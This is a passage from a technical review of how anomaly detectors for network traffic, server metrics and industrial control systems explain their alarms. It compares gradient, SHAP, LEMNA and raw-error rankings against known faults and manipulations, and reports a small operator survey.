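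They compared the variational autoencoder with a plain autoencoder that had the same layers, and with a simple baseline that treats the features as independent. The baseline measures how many standard deviations each feature is from its mean, then multiplies together the average, the standard deviation and the maximum of these distances. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on the test days. The last row shows a method that uses labelled attacks.

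| Method | Denial of service | Botnet | Scan, one to one | Scan, four to four | Spam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0.875 | 0.722 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.906 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.898 | 0.915 | 0.961 | 0.945 | 0.791 | 0.902 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.983 | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.958 | 0.908 | 0.947 |
| Gradient fingerprints | 0.980 | 0.914 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.962 |

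Most of the variational model's lead over the plain autoencoder comes from spam and from the denial-of-service attack, which sends packets too slowly to disrupt the network. The independent-features baseline did better than both autoencoders on spam and port scans, which probe a machine for open ports. For those attacks, listing the features furthest from their means would be an obvious alternative way to explain an alert, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test it. No method could detect traffic from blacklisted addresses, and the averages exclude that traffic.

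Analysts still have a lot of work even when the AUC is high. Nguyen and colleagues suggest flagging perhaps 5 percent of points, which would mean about 144,000 alerts on the last test day. Nobody can read that many explanations, so grouping the alerts may be more useful than explaining each one.

### Fingerprints and clusters

A gradient fingerprint is the average gradient of a known type of attack. Nguyen and colleagues use it to search for similar traffic:

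1. Compute the gradient of the bound for each labelled example of an attack.
2. Average these gradients over the examples to get 53 numbers.
3. Compute the gradient of each new data point.
4. Flag the point if its gradient is close enough to the fingerprint.

Distances between normalized gradients worked better than between the original ones. Normalizing scales each gradient to length 1, keeping only its direction. The squared distance between two normalized gradients at an angle θ is 2 − 2cos θ, so a weak attack can match a strong one if both have the same pattern.

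The fingerprints reached an average AUC of 0.962, compared with 0.947 for the reconstruction error. The gain came from scans and spam, while botnet detection got slightly worse, perhaps because botnets behave in several ways and averaging blurs the differences. The fingerprints had an advantage in this comparison, because only they use labels. The test was also fairly easy, since the scans, botnet traffic and denial-of-service attacks came from the day after the training examples. Fingerprints made from raw features or reconstruction errors might have worked just as well, but Nguyen and colleagues did not try them.

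Analysts without labels can cluster the gradients and inspect similar points together. Nguyen and colleagues divided the training data into 100 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. Two clusters contained 92.4 percent of the denial-of-service points, and four others held the rest. Two clusters contained 74.3 percent of the spam points, and the rest were spread over eleven others.

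Gradients therefore group similar attacks together. How much time this saves depends on how much harmless traffic falls in the same clusters, which Nguyen and colleagues do not report. With six million points in 100 clusters, the average cluster holds 60,000, so a cluster could contain nearly all the attacks of one type and still be mostly normal traffic.

GEE lacks a comparison with raw inputs. Tian and Wang (2026) made one in *Explainable AI for Network Intrusion Detection in Modern In-Vehicle Networks*, though for a plain autoencoder and without gradients. They clustered attacks on a car's internal network by p-values that indicate how anomalous each feature is under the autoencoder, which worked better than clustering the inputs themselves. Denial-of-service attacks and random messages formed distinguishable groups, but forged messages and replayed recordings remained hard to separate.

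None of these results establishes that the features with the largest gradients are the right ones. For spam, Nguyen and colleagues show nine such features, five with positive gradients and four with negative ones. Their error bars show one standard error of the average over many points, so they are little guide to the gradient of a single alert. A consistent mistake would also produce a recognizable fingerprint, because if an attack on one feature always produced large gradients for the same wrong feature, the alerts would still cluster together.

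The data would have allowed a partial check. For example, the denial-of-service attack sends 1,280-bit packets to port 80, so an expert could have listed in advance which features should change. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) does something similar for a supervised classifier, scoring the classifier's explanations against features that security analysts had named.

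### Tests with altered features

Nugraha and Bauschert (2026), in *E2D2*, tested GEE's raw gradient and three related methods on variational and plain autoencoders. The three are the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They used these methods to explain drift, a lasting change in traffic, rather than single alerts. For each window of 500 data points, they took the median attribution of every feature, compared it with the feature's usual attribution in normal traffic, and named the few features that accounted for at least 80 percent of the total shift.

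On five network datasets, they altered five of the 20 features and compared these with the features the method named. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.24 when the five features gradually doubled and 0.22 when they shifted abruptly. These values are low partly because the method named only 1.4 features on average in the gradual case and 2.0 in the abrupt one, so the overlap could not exceed 0.28 and 0.40 even if every name was correct. Most of the features named under gradual drift must therefore have been right. Two names picked at random would score about 0.09. When noise altered only the attack traffic, the overlap fell to 0.12 out of a possible 0.32.

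The medians smooth out much of the variation between data points, so single alerts may be harder to explain. Nugraha and Bauschert do not break down the overlap by gradient method. The choice of method had little effect on drift detection, with a difference of 0.020 in average F1 score between the best and worst. Raw gradients took about 0.3 seconds per data stream, and integrated gradients took about 30 seconds. A PCA-based method that monitors the features directly, without an autoencoder or gradients, detected drift slightly better than Nugraha and Bauschert's best combination, with an F1 score of 0.868 against 0.848.

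*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) tests gradients on individual points with known altered features, though its detector is not an autoencoder. The detector scores a point by how far it lies from the bulk of the data along many directions, and the gradient method multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's distance from its median. The synthetic data had 50 to 200 features, of which three or six were altered. When the altered features shifted independently, the gradient method separated them from normal features with an AUC of 0.993, where a random order would average 0.5. Kernel-free scoring of each feature by itself reached 0.968, and SHAP reached 0.887. When the anomaly instead broke the correlations between features and left each value close to normal, the gradient method fell to 0.680 and SHAP to 0.632.

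## Server monitoring: attributing a recurrent detector's alarm to a channel and a time

GEE reduced each three-minute window of traffic to 53 summary figures before passing it to the autoencoder, so its explanations could not show when in the window an anomaly occurred. Detectors for servers usually keep the sequence of measurements. A server reports dozens of metrics every minute, such as processor load, memory use and disk activity, and each metric's series of values is a channel. An engineer who receives an alarm wants to know which channel went wrong and when.

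### How a recurrent detector reads a window

A recurrent network processes a window of readings one time step at a time and carries a running summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, write the basic version as

h_t = σ(W_in x_t + W_rec h_{t−1} + b),

where x_t contains the readings at time t, W_in, W_rec and b are learned, and σ is a nonlinear function. Each hidden state therefore depends on all earlier readings in the window. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs) add gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state survives each step. If a gate kept 90 percent at every step, 35 percent of the old state would remain after ten steps and 0.5 percent after fifty.

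A recurrent detector's memory can keep the error high after a fault has ended. Suppose a toy detector has one channel that normally reads 0, and it rebuilds each reading as the average of that reading and the previous rebuilt value. The channel jumps to 8 for one minute and then returns to 0. The rebuilt values for that minute and the next two are 4, 2 and 1, so the squared errors are 16, 4 and 1. With a threshold of 3, the alarm continues for a minute after the reading has returned to normal. The raw error of 4 in that extra minute is attached to a normal reading, but Shapley values over the window, with reference values of 0, assign all of it to the jump one minute earlier.

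Explaining a whole window of 38 channels and 100 time steps produces 3,800 attributions per alarm, one for each reading. Exact Shapley values would require evaluating 2³⁸⁰⁰ subsets of readings, a number with 1,144 digits. If the detector scores a new window every minute, each reading appears in 100 successive overlapping windows and can have a different attribution in each. An hour of continuous alarms then produces 228,000 attributions.

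### Treating channels or events as players

Summing the attributions over time gives one number for each of the 38 channels, and summing them over channels gives one for each of the 100 time steps. Positive and negative values can cancel in these sums. Summing absolute values avoids this, but the results no longer add up to the score.

The Shapley calculation can also treat a whole channel as one player, replacing all 100 of its readings together. This can give a different result from summing the values of individual readings. Suppose a score of 12 arises only if three readings are present, two on channel A and one on channel B. Each reading gets 4, so summing gives 8 for A and 4 for B, while treating the channels as players gives 6 for each.

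Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *TimeSHAP*, extended Kernel SHAP to sequences in this way. They wanted to explain a GRU classifier that detects stolen bank accounts from a customer's logins, transactions and changes to account settings. Their method uses either features or events as players and replaces absent ones with training averages. Because a customer's history can include thousands of events, it first merges the old ones:

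1. Split the sequence just before the latest event.
2. Run the model with both parts present, with each part alone and with neither.
3. Calculate the old part's Shapley value, ½[f(old) − f(neither)] + ½[f(both) − f(recent)], where f is the model's output.
4. If its absolute value is below a tolerance, treat the old part as one player. Otherwise move the split back one event and repeat.

On 1,000 flagged sequences, a tolerance of 0.025 reduced the median number of players from 138.5 to 14. With a budget of 32,000 subsets, the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10 to 58 percent. The relative standard deviation of the attributions over ten runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98, so the typical variation between runs was still about as large as the average value.

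To attribute the score to single readings, the method selects the most relevant channels and time steps. It gives each reading from a selected channel at a selected time step its own value and groups the rest. Three relevant channels and five relevant time steps would produce 25 groups instead of 3,800 separate readings.

The latest event contributed 41 percent of the fraud score on average, so explaining that event alone would leave out more than half of the score. In one sequence with a score of 0.84, the latest transaction contributed 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. This explanation is plausible because a settings change followed by a login and a transaction is a known sign of a stolen account, but Bento and colleagues did not test how often the method identifies the right event.

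A tolerance of 0.025 is easy to interpret for a fraud score between 0 and 1, but a reconstruction error has no upper limit, so an engineer would have to set the tolerance relative to the size of the error. Replacing a whole channel with its average can also create a new anomaly, as can replacing a single feature with its average.

Merging old time steps makes sense if the detector scores only the latest reading and older readings have less influence on that score. If the score sums errors over the whole window, a fault 90 minutes ago can affect it as much as one now. The merging test can also miss old readings whose contributions are large but cancel out.

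### Gradient-based SHAP on an LSTM autoencoder

Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values with a randomized version of integrated gradients. For each draw, it takes a new reference window from the background set and uses the gradient at one random point on the line between that window and the flagged window. It then averages the results over many draws.

*Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control System Cybersecurity* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a detector for a gas pipeline. An LSTM autoencoder reconstructs each window, and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, decides whether the difference between the window and its reconstruction is anomalous. The detector found 96.3 percent of the anomalies, and 84.7 percent of its alarms were correct.

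Gradient SHAP needs a single output or a list of outputs, but the autoencoder produces a table of channels by time steps. Do and colleagues therefore copied the autoencoder and added a layer that flattens this table into a list. The resulting attributions explain the rebuilt values, not the reconstruction error or the support vector machine's decision. Each rebuilt value has its own set of attributions, so a window of 38 channels and 100 steps would have 3,800 × 3,800, or about 14.4 million. Adding a layer that computes the error, as Antwarg and colleagues described, would reduce this to 3,800 attributions and explain the error, which is closer to the alarm than the rebuilt values are.

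For one anomalous window, the highest-ranked features were the controller's cycle time, the solenoid valve and the controller's reset rate. Do and colleagues suggest that engineers check the controller and the valve first, then the pump, and infer a cyberattack if all the physical components work. But they do not compare the ranking with the actual cause of that anomaly. A software error could also cause an anomaly while every physical component works.

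### OmniAnomaly's ranking of server channels

Su, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust anomaly detection for multivariate time series through stochastic recurrent neural network*, introduced OmniAnomaly, a variational autoencoder with GRUs in its encoder and decoder. Its compressed representation of the data also evolves from one time step to the next. They released it with the Server Machine Dataset, which contains about five weeks of readings from 38 channels on each of 28 servers at a large internet company.

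OmniAnomaly reads a window of 100 minutes but scores only the last one. The score is

S_t = log p(x_t | z_{t−w:t}),

where x_t contains the latest readings, z_{t−w:t} is the sequence of compressed forms and w is the window length. A low score means that the readings are improbable, so the detector raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. The decoder gives each channel a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ and treats the channels as independent given the compressed forms. The score is therefore a sum with one term per channel:

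S_t = Σᵢ [ −½ ln(2πσᵢ²) − (xᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) ].

Su and colleagues rank the channels from the lowest term to the highest. The ranking requires no extra runs of the model and reduces 3,800 possible attributions to 38. It resembles a raw-error ranking, except that each error is measured against the variation the model predicts. Smearing can still affect it, and it does not show which earlier minutes shaped the reconstruction.

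The first part of each term can affect the order too. Suppose one channel has σ = 0.2 and the decoder rebuilds it perfectly, while another has σ = 0.02 and is off by 0.04, or two standard deviations. Their terms are 0.69 and 0.99, so the first channel ranks as more anomalous even though it was rebuilt perfectly. The order reverses once the second channel is off by more than about 2.15 standard deviations. Ranking by the squared error divided by σ² would avoid this.

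Domain experts used incident reports to label the channels involved in each anomaly. To compare the ranking with these labels, Su and colleagues used the hit rate, which *Deep Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) traces to a measure for recommender systems. If g channels are involved, HitRate@100% is the share of them among the first g in the ranking, and HitRate@150% is the share among the first 1.5 × g. With four involved channels, a ranking that places three of them in the first four and the fourth in sixth place scores 0.75 on HitRate@100% and 1 on HitRate@150%. A random ranking of 38 channels would average 0.11 and 0.16, respectively. Su and colleagues reported an accuracy of up to 0.89.

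### How hard the server anomalies are

Later tests suggest that much of this success is due to the dataset. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports a HitRate@150% of 0.83 for OmniAnomaly on the server data. It also reports that OmniAnomaly ranked at least one true channel in the top three for 92.7 percent of anomalies, and an LSTM autoencoder did so for 93.6 percent. Ranking channels by their raw readings, with no model to reconstruct them, did so for 96.4 percent.

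This top-three measure is lenient when an anomaly involves many channels. If ten of 38 channels are involved, a random ranking would succeed 61 percent of the time. But the raw readings had the same advantage, so the comparison still shows that the recurrent models added nothing on this measure. On data from a water treatment plant, however, both OmniAnomaly and the best autoencoder beat the raw readings, succeeding for 38 and 63 percent of anomalies, compared with 31 percent.

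*Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for detection. The study ran OmniAnomaly 100 times on each of the 28 servers and compared it with PCA and with a score that is the absolute value of the average of the 38 standardized readings. The table gives the mean F1 score. The automatic threshold comes from the most extreme training scores, while the best threshold gives the highest F1 score on the labelled test data. "Whole segment" means that a single flagged minute counts as detecting an entire anomaly.

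| Threshold and counting rule | OmniAnomaly | PCA | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, whole segment | 0.746 | 0.594 | 0.567 |
| Best, whole segment | 0.933 | 0.930 | 0.886 |
| Automatic, minute by minute | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.217 |
| Best, minute by minute | 0.312 | 0.485 | 0.414 |

Su and colleagues reported 0.886 with an automatic threshold and the whole-segment rule. OmniAnomaly clearly beats PCA only in the first row. Even the average reading does better than OmniAnomaly when each minute is scored separately. The PCA score here adds up weighted distances between the reading and the principal directions, unlike the reconstruction error in the earlier sections. For large deviations, the score mostly reflects how far the reading is from the mean.

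With the automatic threshold, OmniAnomaly flagged on average only about 21 percent of each anomaly's length. An engineer who reads explanations only during alarms would therefore see them for a small part of the incident. Detection delay, which also affects when an explanation becomes available, matters more in industrial plants, where a fault can spread from one sensor to others.

### A benchmark with 171 channels

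The cloud storage benchmark by Stanzione and colleagues is a harder test of localization. They trained detectors on 83 normal series and compared 18 methods. OmniAnomaly was among the best at detecting anomalies. They then tested the channel scores of OmniAnomaly and two other good detectors: a convolutional neural network that forecasts the next reading, and KMeansAD, which measures how far a window is from the nearest cluster of windows.

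They scored the rankings by normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). An affected channel in position r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) to the total, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. NDCG divides this total by the highest possible total, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Fault | Affected channels (average) | Random order | OmniAnomaly | CNN | KMeansAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single disk | 4 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
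| Several disks at once | 12 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Disks at different times | 11.27 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Single server | 47 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Servers at different times | 94 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Gradual server degradation | 47 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Storage processes on one server | 47 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Storage processes on several servers at once | 100.7 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
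| Storage processes at different times | 114.56 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

OmniAnomaly beat a random order by 0.02 to 0.03 for failures of storage processes and did worse than random for the other six types of fault. The other two detectors were no more reliable.

The number of affected channels explains most of the differences between rows. If NDCG counts only the first few positions, and at least that many channels are affected, the average score of a random order equals the share of channels affected. That share is 4/171, or 0.02, for a single disk and 47/171, or 0.27, for a single server, close to the random scores in the table. When components fail at different times, fewer channels are affected at any one moment, which probably explains why the random scores are lower than the shares calculated from the total number of affected channels. A random order scores 0.57 for several groups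 of storage processes, so OmniAnomaly's 0.60 there is only slightly better than random, although it is much higher than its 0.17 for a single server.

The labels add to the difficulty. A server has 47 metrics, 19 of its own and four for each of its seven disks. Faults in the storage processes of one server also have 47 labelled metrics on average, so the labels seem to cover every metric of that server, including those of its operating system disk. Killing one to three of the server's six storage processes may leave many of these metrics almost unchanged. A ranking by how much each channel changed would then place them low and lose points.

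When a disk fails, the labels cover only that disk's four metrics. Its reads and writes may fall to zero, which need not be unusual for a disk. Meanwhile, the system rebuilds the lost data on other disks, so the largest errors could be on healthy disks. The experts who labelled the Server Machine Dataset worked from incident reports, which probably favoured channels that had visibly changed. This may be one reason simple rankings did so well on that dataset.

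Stanzione and colleagues tested only the detectors' scores for each channel. They did not test SHAP, gradients or repair searches, any of which might trace errors on healthy disks back to the one that failed.

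## Water and chemical plants: testing attributions on 156 manipulations

Few of the tests on server data tried SHAP or gradients on faults whose location was known. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, ran such tests on industrial control systems (ICS), the networks of sensors, actuators and controllers that run plants. Sensors take measurements, such as the level in a tank, and actuators carry out commands, such as opening a valve. An attacker with access to the network can replace sensor or actuator values, so that the controllers act on false information. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) describes an attack on a water treatment plant that fixes a tank's level reading at a low value, which makes the tank overflow. An operator has to find the false value, but by the time of the alarm many other readings may have changed because the plant has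 physically responded to the attack.

### Three plants and five detectors

Two of the datasets come from working test plants in Singapore. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) purifies water in six stages with 51 sensors and actuators, and WADI is a water distribution system. The plants' operators carried out 32 attacks on SWaT and 15 on WADI, and recorded when each attack started and ended and which values it replaced. Some attacks replaced several values at once. Fung and colleagues counted each replaced value separately, which gave 43 manipulations for SWaT and 24 for WADI.

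They added 89 manipulations from a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process. For each of 25 sensors and actuators, they ran four 40-hour simulations that shifted its value by −2, +2, +3 or +5 standard deviations. Eleven of the 100 runs shut the simulated plant down and produced no usable data. The simulator calculates how the rest of the process reacts, so the other readings stay physically possible. This makes the test more realistic than overwriting one feature in a finished record, as Takeishi did with the vehicle data.

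The size of a manipulation is

magnitude = |max x′(t) − mean x(t)| / sd x(t),

where x′ is the false signal and x is the feature's normal signal. The real attacks ranged from 0.06, which is well within normal operation, to 91.

The five detectors are three neural networks and two statistical models, and none is an autoencoder. The neural networks are a convolutional network (CNN), a GRU and an LSTM, which forecast the plant's next state from the previous 50 time steps. Their anomaly score is the mean squared forecast error over all features, and they raise an alarm when it exceeds the 99.95th percentile of the errors on held-out normal data. The statistical models treat each feature separately. The autoregressive model (AR) predicts a feature from its last ten values. PASAD projects a feature's recent history onto a subspace learned from normal data and measures how far the result is from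 the centre of that data.

A manipulation counted as detected if the score exceeded the threshold at any point during the manipulation. Normal data exceed the neural networks' threshold about once in 2,000 time steps, so a few of these detections may be false alarms that occurred during an attack by chance.

### Attribution methods for a forecaster

Fung and colleagues' raw-error ranking orders the features by squared forecast error. This error uses each feature's latest reading, which the forecaster does not receive as input. SHAP and gradients instead divide an output among the 50 earlier time steps, so they can find a manipulation only once it has entered that window.

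The saliency map multiplies each input by its gradient:

A(X) = X × ∂MSE(X)/∂X,

where X is the input window and MSE is the mean squared forecast error. SHAP and LIME need a model with a single output, so Fung and colleagues followed Antwarg and colleagues and explained the forecast for the feature with the largest error. The result is an explanation of one forecast, not of the alarm, and the raw errors determine which forecast that is.

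They treated LEMNA in the same way. Its inventors designed it for security models, whose inputs often depend on one another. Like LIME, it runs the model on altered copies of the input, but it fits a mixture of several linear models instead of one:

f(x) ≈ Σₖ πₖ (βₖ · x),

where πₖ is the weight of the k-th linear model and βₖ contains its coefficients. The mixture can follow a curved relationship more closely than a single line can. LEMNA also limits the sum of the differences between neighbouring coefficients, a technique known as the fused lasso. This encourages it to give similar importance to neighbouring inputs, such as successive readings in a sequence.

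To choose among ten methods, Fung and colleagues first ran an artificial test. They took a normal window and treated the model's forecast for it as the true next reading, so the error was zero. They then shifted one input feature by two standard deviations. That shift was the only source of error, so a good method should rank the shifted feature first. For the CNN on SWaT, the shifted feature's average rank was 16.4 by raw error, 2.6 by both saliency map and SHAP, and 3.8 by LEMNA. LIME, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad did worse. Fung and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients do poorly because no single reference point represents a plant's normal behaviour.

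The artificial test puts the raw-error ranking at a disadvantage because it alters only the earlier readings, while the raw error measures the latest one. In a real attack, the latest reading is false too.

### How often the largest error is on the right feature

An operator may have to check many sensors before reaching the manipulated one, so Fung and colleagues measured how far down the ranked list it was. Their AvgRank is the position of the manipulated feature divided by the number of features, averaged over all cases. If the manipulated feature is fifth of 50 in one case and 15th of 50 in another, the AvgRank is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. Lower values are better, and a random order scores about 0.5.

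The table shows the results of the raw-error ranking at the moment of the first alarm.

| Detector | Detected, of 156 | Ranked first | In top five | In top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |

The percentages cover only the detected manipulations. Of all 156 manipulations, the CNN both raised an alarm and put the largest error on the right feature in 40, or 26 percent. The GRU and the LSTM did so in 17 percent.

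Earlier researchers were more optimistic. Kravchik and Shabtai, who also used a CNN on SWaT, found the attacked component among the few largest errors for eight of ten attacks, but the dataset contains 32 attacks. Hwang and Lee tested only two attacks, on another dataset.

The statistical models detected the most manipulations but were the least accurate at locating them. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the models treating each feature separately. When a tank level responds to a false valve signal, a model that treats the level separately from the valve flags the level as anomalous.

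The AvgRank does not show how often the right feature is ranked first. The CNN ranked it first more often than the GRU did, yet its AvgRank is worse because a few very low positions have a large effect on the average. The two networks also detected different manipulations, so neither measure compares them on the same set.

SHAP, saliency maps and LEMNA all did worse than raw errors at the moment of the alarm. For the CNN, their AvgRanks were 0.224, 0.257 and 0.246, against 0.187 for raw errors (lower is better), and the order was similar for the other two networks.

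### Why the timing matters

In one SWaT attack, the attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, to 16, and the plant began to shut down its reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's forecast error was too small to trigger an alarm. The GRU raised an alarm more than 100 seconds later, when the plant had responded and many other readings had drifted from their forecasts.

The right method can change from one time step to the next, as a small example shows. Suppose two sensors, A and B, normally agree, and a forecaster predicts that both will next show A's last reading. An attacker then sets A to 5 while B stays at 0, with readings measured as deviations from the average.

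At the first false reading, the window contains only zeros, so both forecasts are 0. The squared errors are 25 for A and 0 for B, so the raw-error ranking correctly puts A first. The saliency map gives 0 to both sensors because it multiplies the gradient by inputs of 0. One step later, the window contains A's reading of 5, and the forecaster predicts 5 for both. The errors are now 0 for A and 25 for B, so the raw-error ranking wrongly puts B first. The saliency map gives 25 to A and 0 to B. SHAP also attributes the forecast for B entirely to A.

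In a real plant, the controllers then react to the false reading and alter other values. A window from late in an attack therefore contains both the manipulation and its consequences. To see how much this matters, Fung and colleagues grouped the detected manipulations by the delay between their start and the alarm. The table gives the AvgRank for the CNN.

| Delay of the alarm | Cases | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
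|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 time steps | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

Half of the alarms came before the manipulation had filled the window, and every method performed worst on these early alarms. LEMNA's 0.388 is close to what a random order would give. Saliency maps and SHAP were clearly better in the middle group than in the late one, which fits the idea that the plant's reaction makes them less accurate. Raw errors were far better in the late group than in the other two, and LEMNA did not get worse there. However, the groups contain different attacks, and the middle one has only ten, so the delay may not be the only reason for these differences.

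Fung and colleagues therefore also computed all attributions for a window that begins when the manipulation does. Each method then receives 50 time steps of manipulated data and as little as possible of the later reaction to the manipulation. The table compares the results with those for the window that precedes the alarm, for the same detected manipulations.

| Method | CNN, at alarm | CNN, aligned | GRU, at alarm | GRU, aligned | LSTM, at alarm | LSTM, aligned |
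|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.164 | 0.221 | 0.150 | 0.248 | 0.192 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.139 | 0.214 | 0.171 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.242 | 0.083 | 0.236 | 0.107 |

LEMNA improves from one of the weakest methods to the best by a wide margin. Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods from machine learning outperform raw errors when the window starts with the anomaly, but their figures support this only for LEMNA. SHAP is ahead of raw errors by 0.007 for the GRU and 0.006 for the LSTM but behind by 0.003 for the CNN. Saliency maps tie with raw errors once and do worse twice.

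The aligned window also requires information that operators lack, and the slides for Fung and colleagues' talk describe it as "ideal, but unknown in real time". Without the aligned window, LEMNA loses much of its lead. When Fung and colleagues excluded early alarms and used the window before each remaining alarm, LEMNA scored 0.101 for the CNN, 0.116 for the GRU and 0.115 for the LSTM, compared with 0.121, 0.092 and 0.142 for raw errors.

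Attributions may be more useful after an incident, when engineers can search stored data and try several starting points. They can also help with manipulations the detector missed, if engineers have another reason to suspect that period, such as a damaged pump or an overflow. With aligned windows, LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.106 for manipulations the CNN missed, about the same as for those it detected, while the AvgRank of raw errors rose from 0.164 for detected manipulations to 0.334 for missed ones.

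### Small changes, sensors and valves

All methods ranked the right feature higher when the manipulation was larger. For the three neural networks, the correlation between the logarithm of the manipulation's magnitude and the feature's relative position ranged from −0.34 to −0.61. The strongest correlation accounts for only about 37 percent of the variation in position.

The kind of component also mattered. The table gives the AvgRank for the CNN with aligned windows over all 156 manipulations. The pattern was similar for the GRU and the LSTM.

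| Method | Sensors | Actuators with continuous values | Actuators with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

SHAP, saliency maps and LEMNA ranked continuous actuators, such as a valve that can open by any amount, near the top of the list but had trouble with categorical ones, which are only on or off. An AvgRank of 0.29 corresponds to about 15th place among SWaT's 51 features. Fung and colleagues suspect that the methods fail because they treat the numbers for "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale.

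Magnitude may explain part of the gap. A valve that is open half the time, coded as 1 for open and 0 for closed, has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so either false state has a magnitude of only 1. The type of plant could also contribute, because the simulated chemical process has continuous actuators and most of SWaT's are switches. The analysis tested one property at a time, so it does not separate these influences.

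### Adding the scores together

Since the methods fail at different times and on different components, Fung and colleagues combined three of them. They normalized the raw errors, saliency maps and LEMNA scores and added them up:

- for a sensor, s = s_raw + s_saliency + s_LEMNA;
- for an actuator, s = s_raw + β (s_saliency + s_LEMNA).

A β above 1 gives the attribution methods more weight for actuators, where raw errors do poorly. In the example with sensors A and B, the sum ranks A first at both time steps if LEMNA agrees with the saliency map. Raw errors determine the ranking at the first step, and the other two scores outweigh them at the second.

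For the CNN, the combination had a lower AvgRank than any single method at most points in the first 150 time steps, whether Fung and colleagues counted from the start of the manipulation or from the alarm. It did best with β = 2.5 and a wait of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. It is the most practical option they tested because it works well without knowing when the manipulation started.

β was chosen on the same manipulations used for the evaluation, so the results probably look somewhat better than they would at a new plant. Still, the best value for the CNN was fairly stable, staying between 1.5 and 3.25 across three datasets and two ways of timing the window. The combination is unlikely to do well with on-off actuators, because each of its three parts does badly with them.

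### Seven operators and a list of suspects

Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who work with control systems whether an imperfect ranking would help them. Their jobs ranged from security engineer in electricity transmission to supervisor of ground control for unmanned vehicles. All seven had experience with rule-based anomaly detection, and four had used machine-learning detectors.

The survey displayed a sample alert for a simulated attack on SWaT. Each row listed a component's code, current value, anomaly score and alert level. A pressure sensor with a score of 10.11 and a valve with 8.74 were at the top, both marked "high". From the fourth row on, the scores were about 0.5 and the level was "medium". The participants then rated hypothetical versions of this list from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The versions differed in length and in how often the manipulated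 component would be missing. The table gives the average ratings, with the share of attacks for which the component would be missing in brackets.

| Components shown, of 34 | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

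The participants found a complete list of all 34 components, which cannot omit the right one, more useful (2.43) than any of the shorter lists with a high error rate.

The high error rates roughly match those of raw errors for the LSTM on SWaT at the moment of the alarm, and the medium ones roughly match those of the best combination of methods. Fung and colleagues conclude that operators would find the combination moderately useful. Only the list of 20, which includes more than half of the components, reached "moderately useful", with a score of 3.14. Lists of two, five and ten scored between 2.00 and 2.86, which they label "slightly useful".

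The ratings may also depend on the other options in each question. Participants rated a 10 percent error rate 4.14 on average for five components, where it was the best option, and 3.14 for 20 components, where it was the middle one. With seven participants, one person changing an answer by one point moves an average by 0.14. Participants did not have to diagnose an attack, so the survey measures their expectations, not whether the lists lead operators to the right component.

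The comments help explain the ratings. Three participants complained of false alarms, which led to "wild goose chases", and two said operators and organizations would be unlikely to trust a model that is often wrong. One preferred at most ten sensors with a very low error rate, depending on how much work it takes to check each one. Others wanted to use the list to choose follow-up tests or to combine it with the plant's logs.

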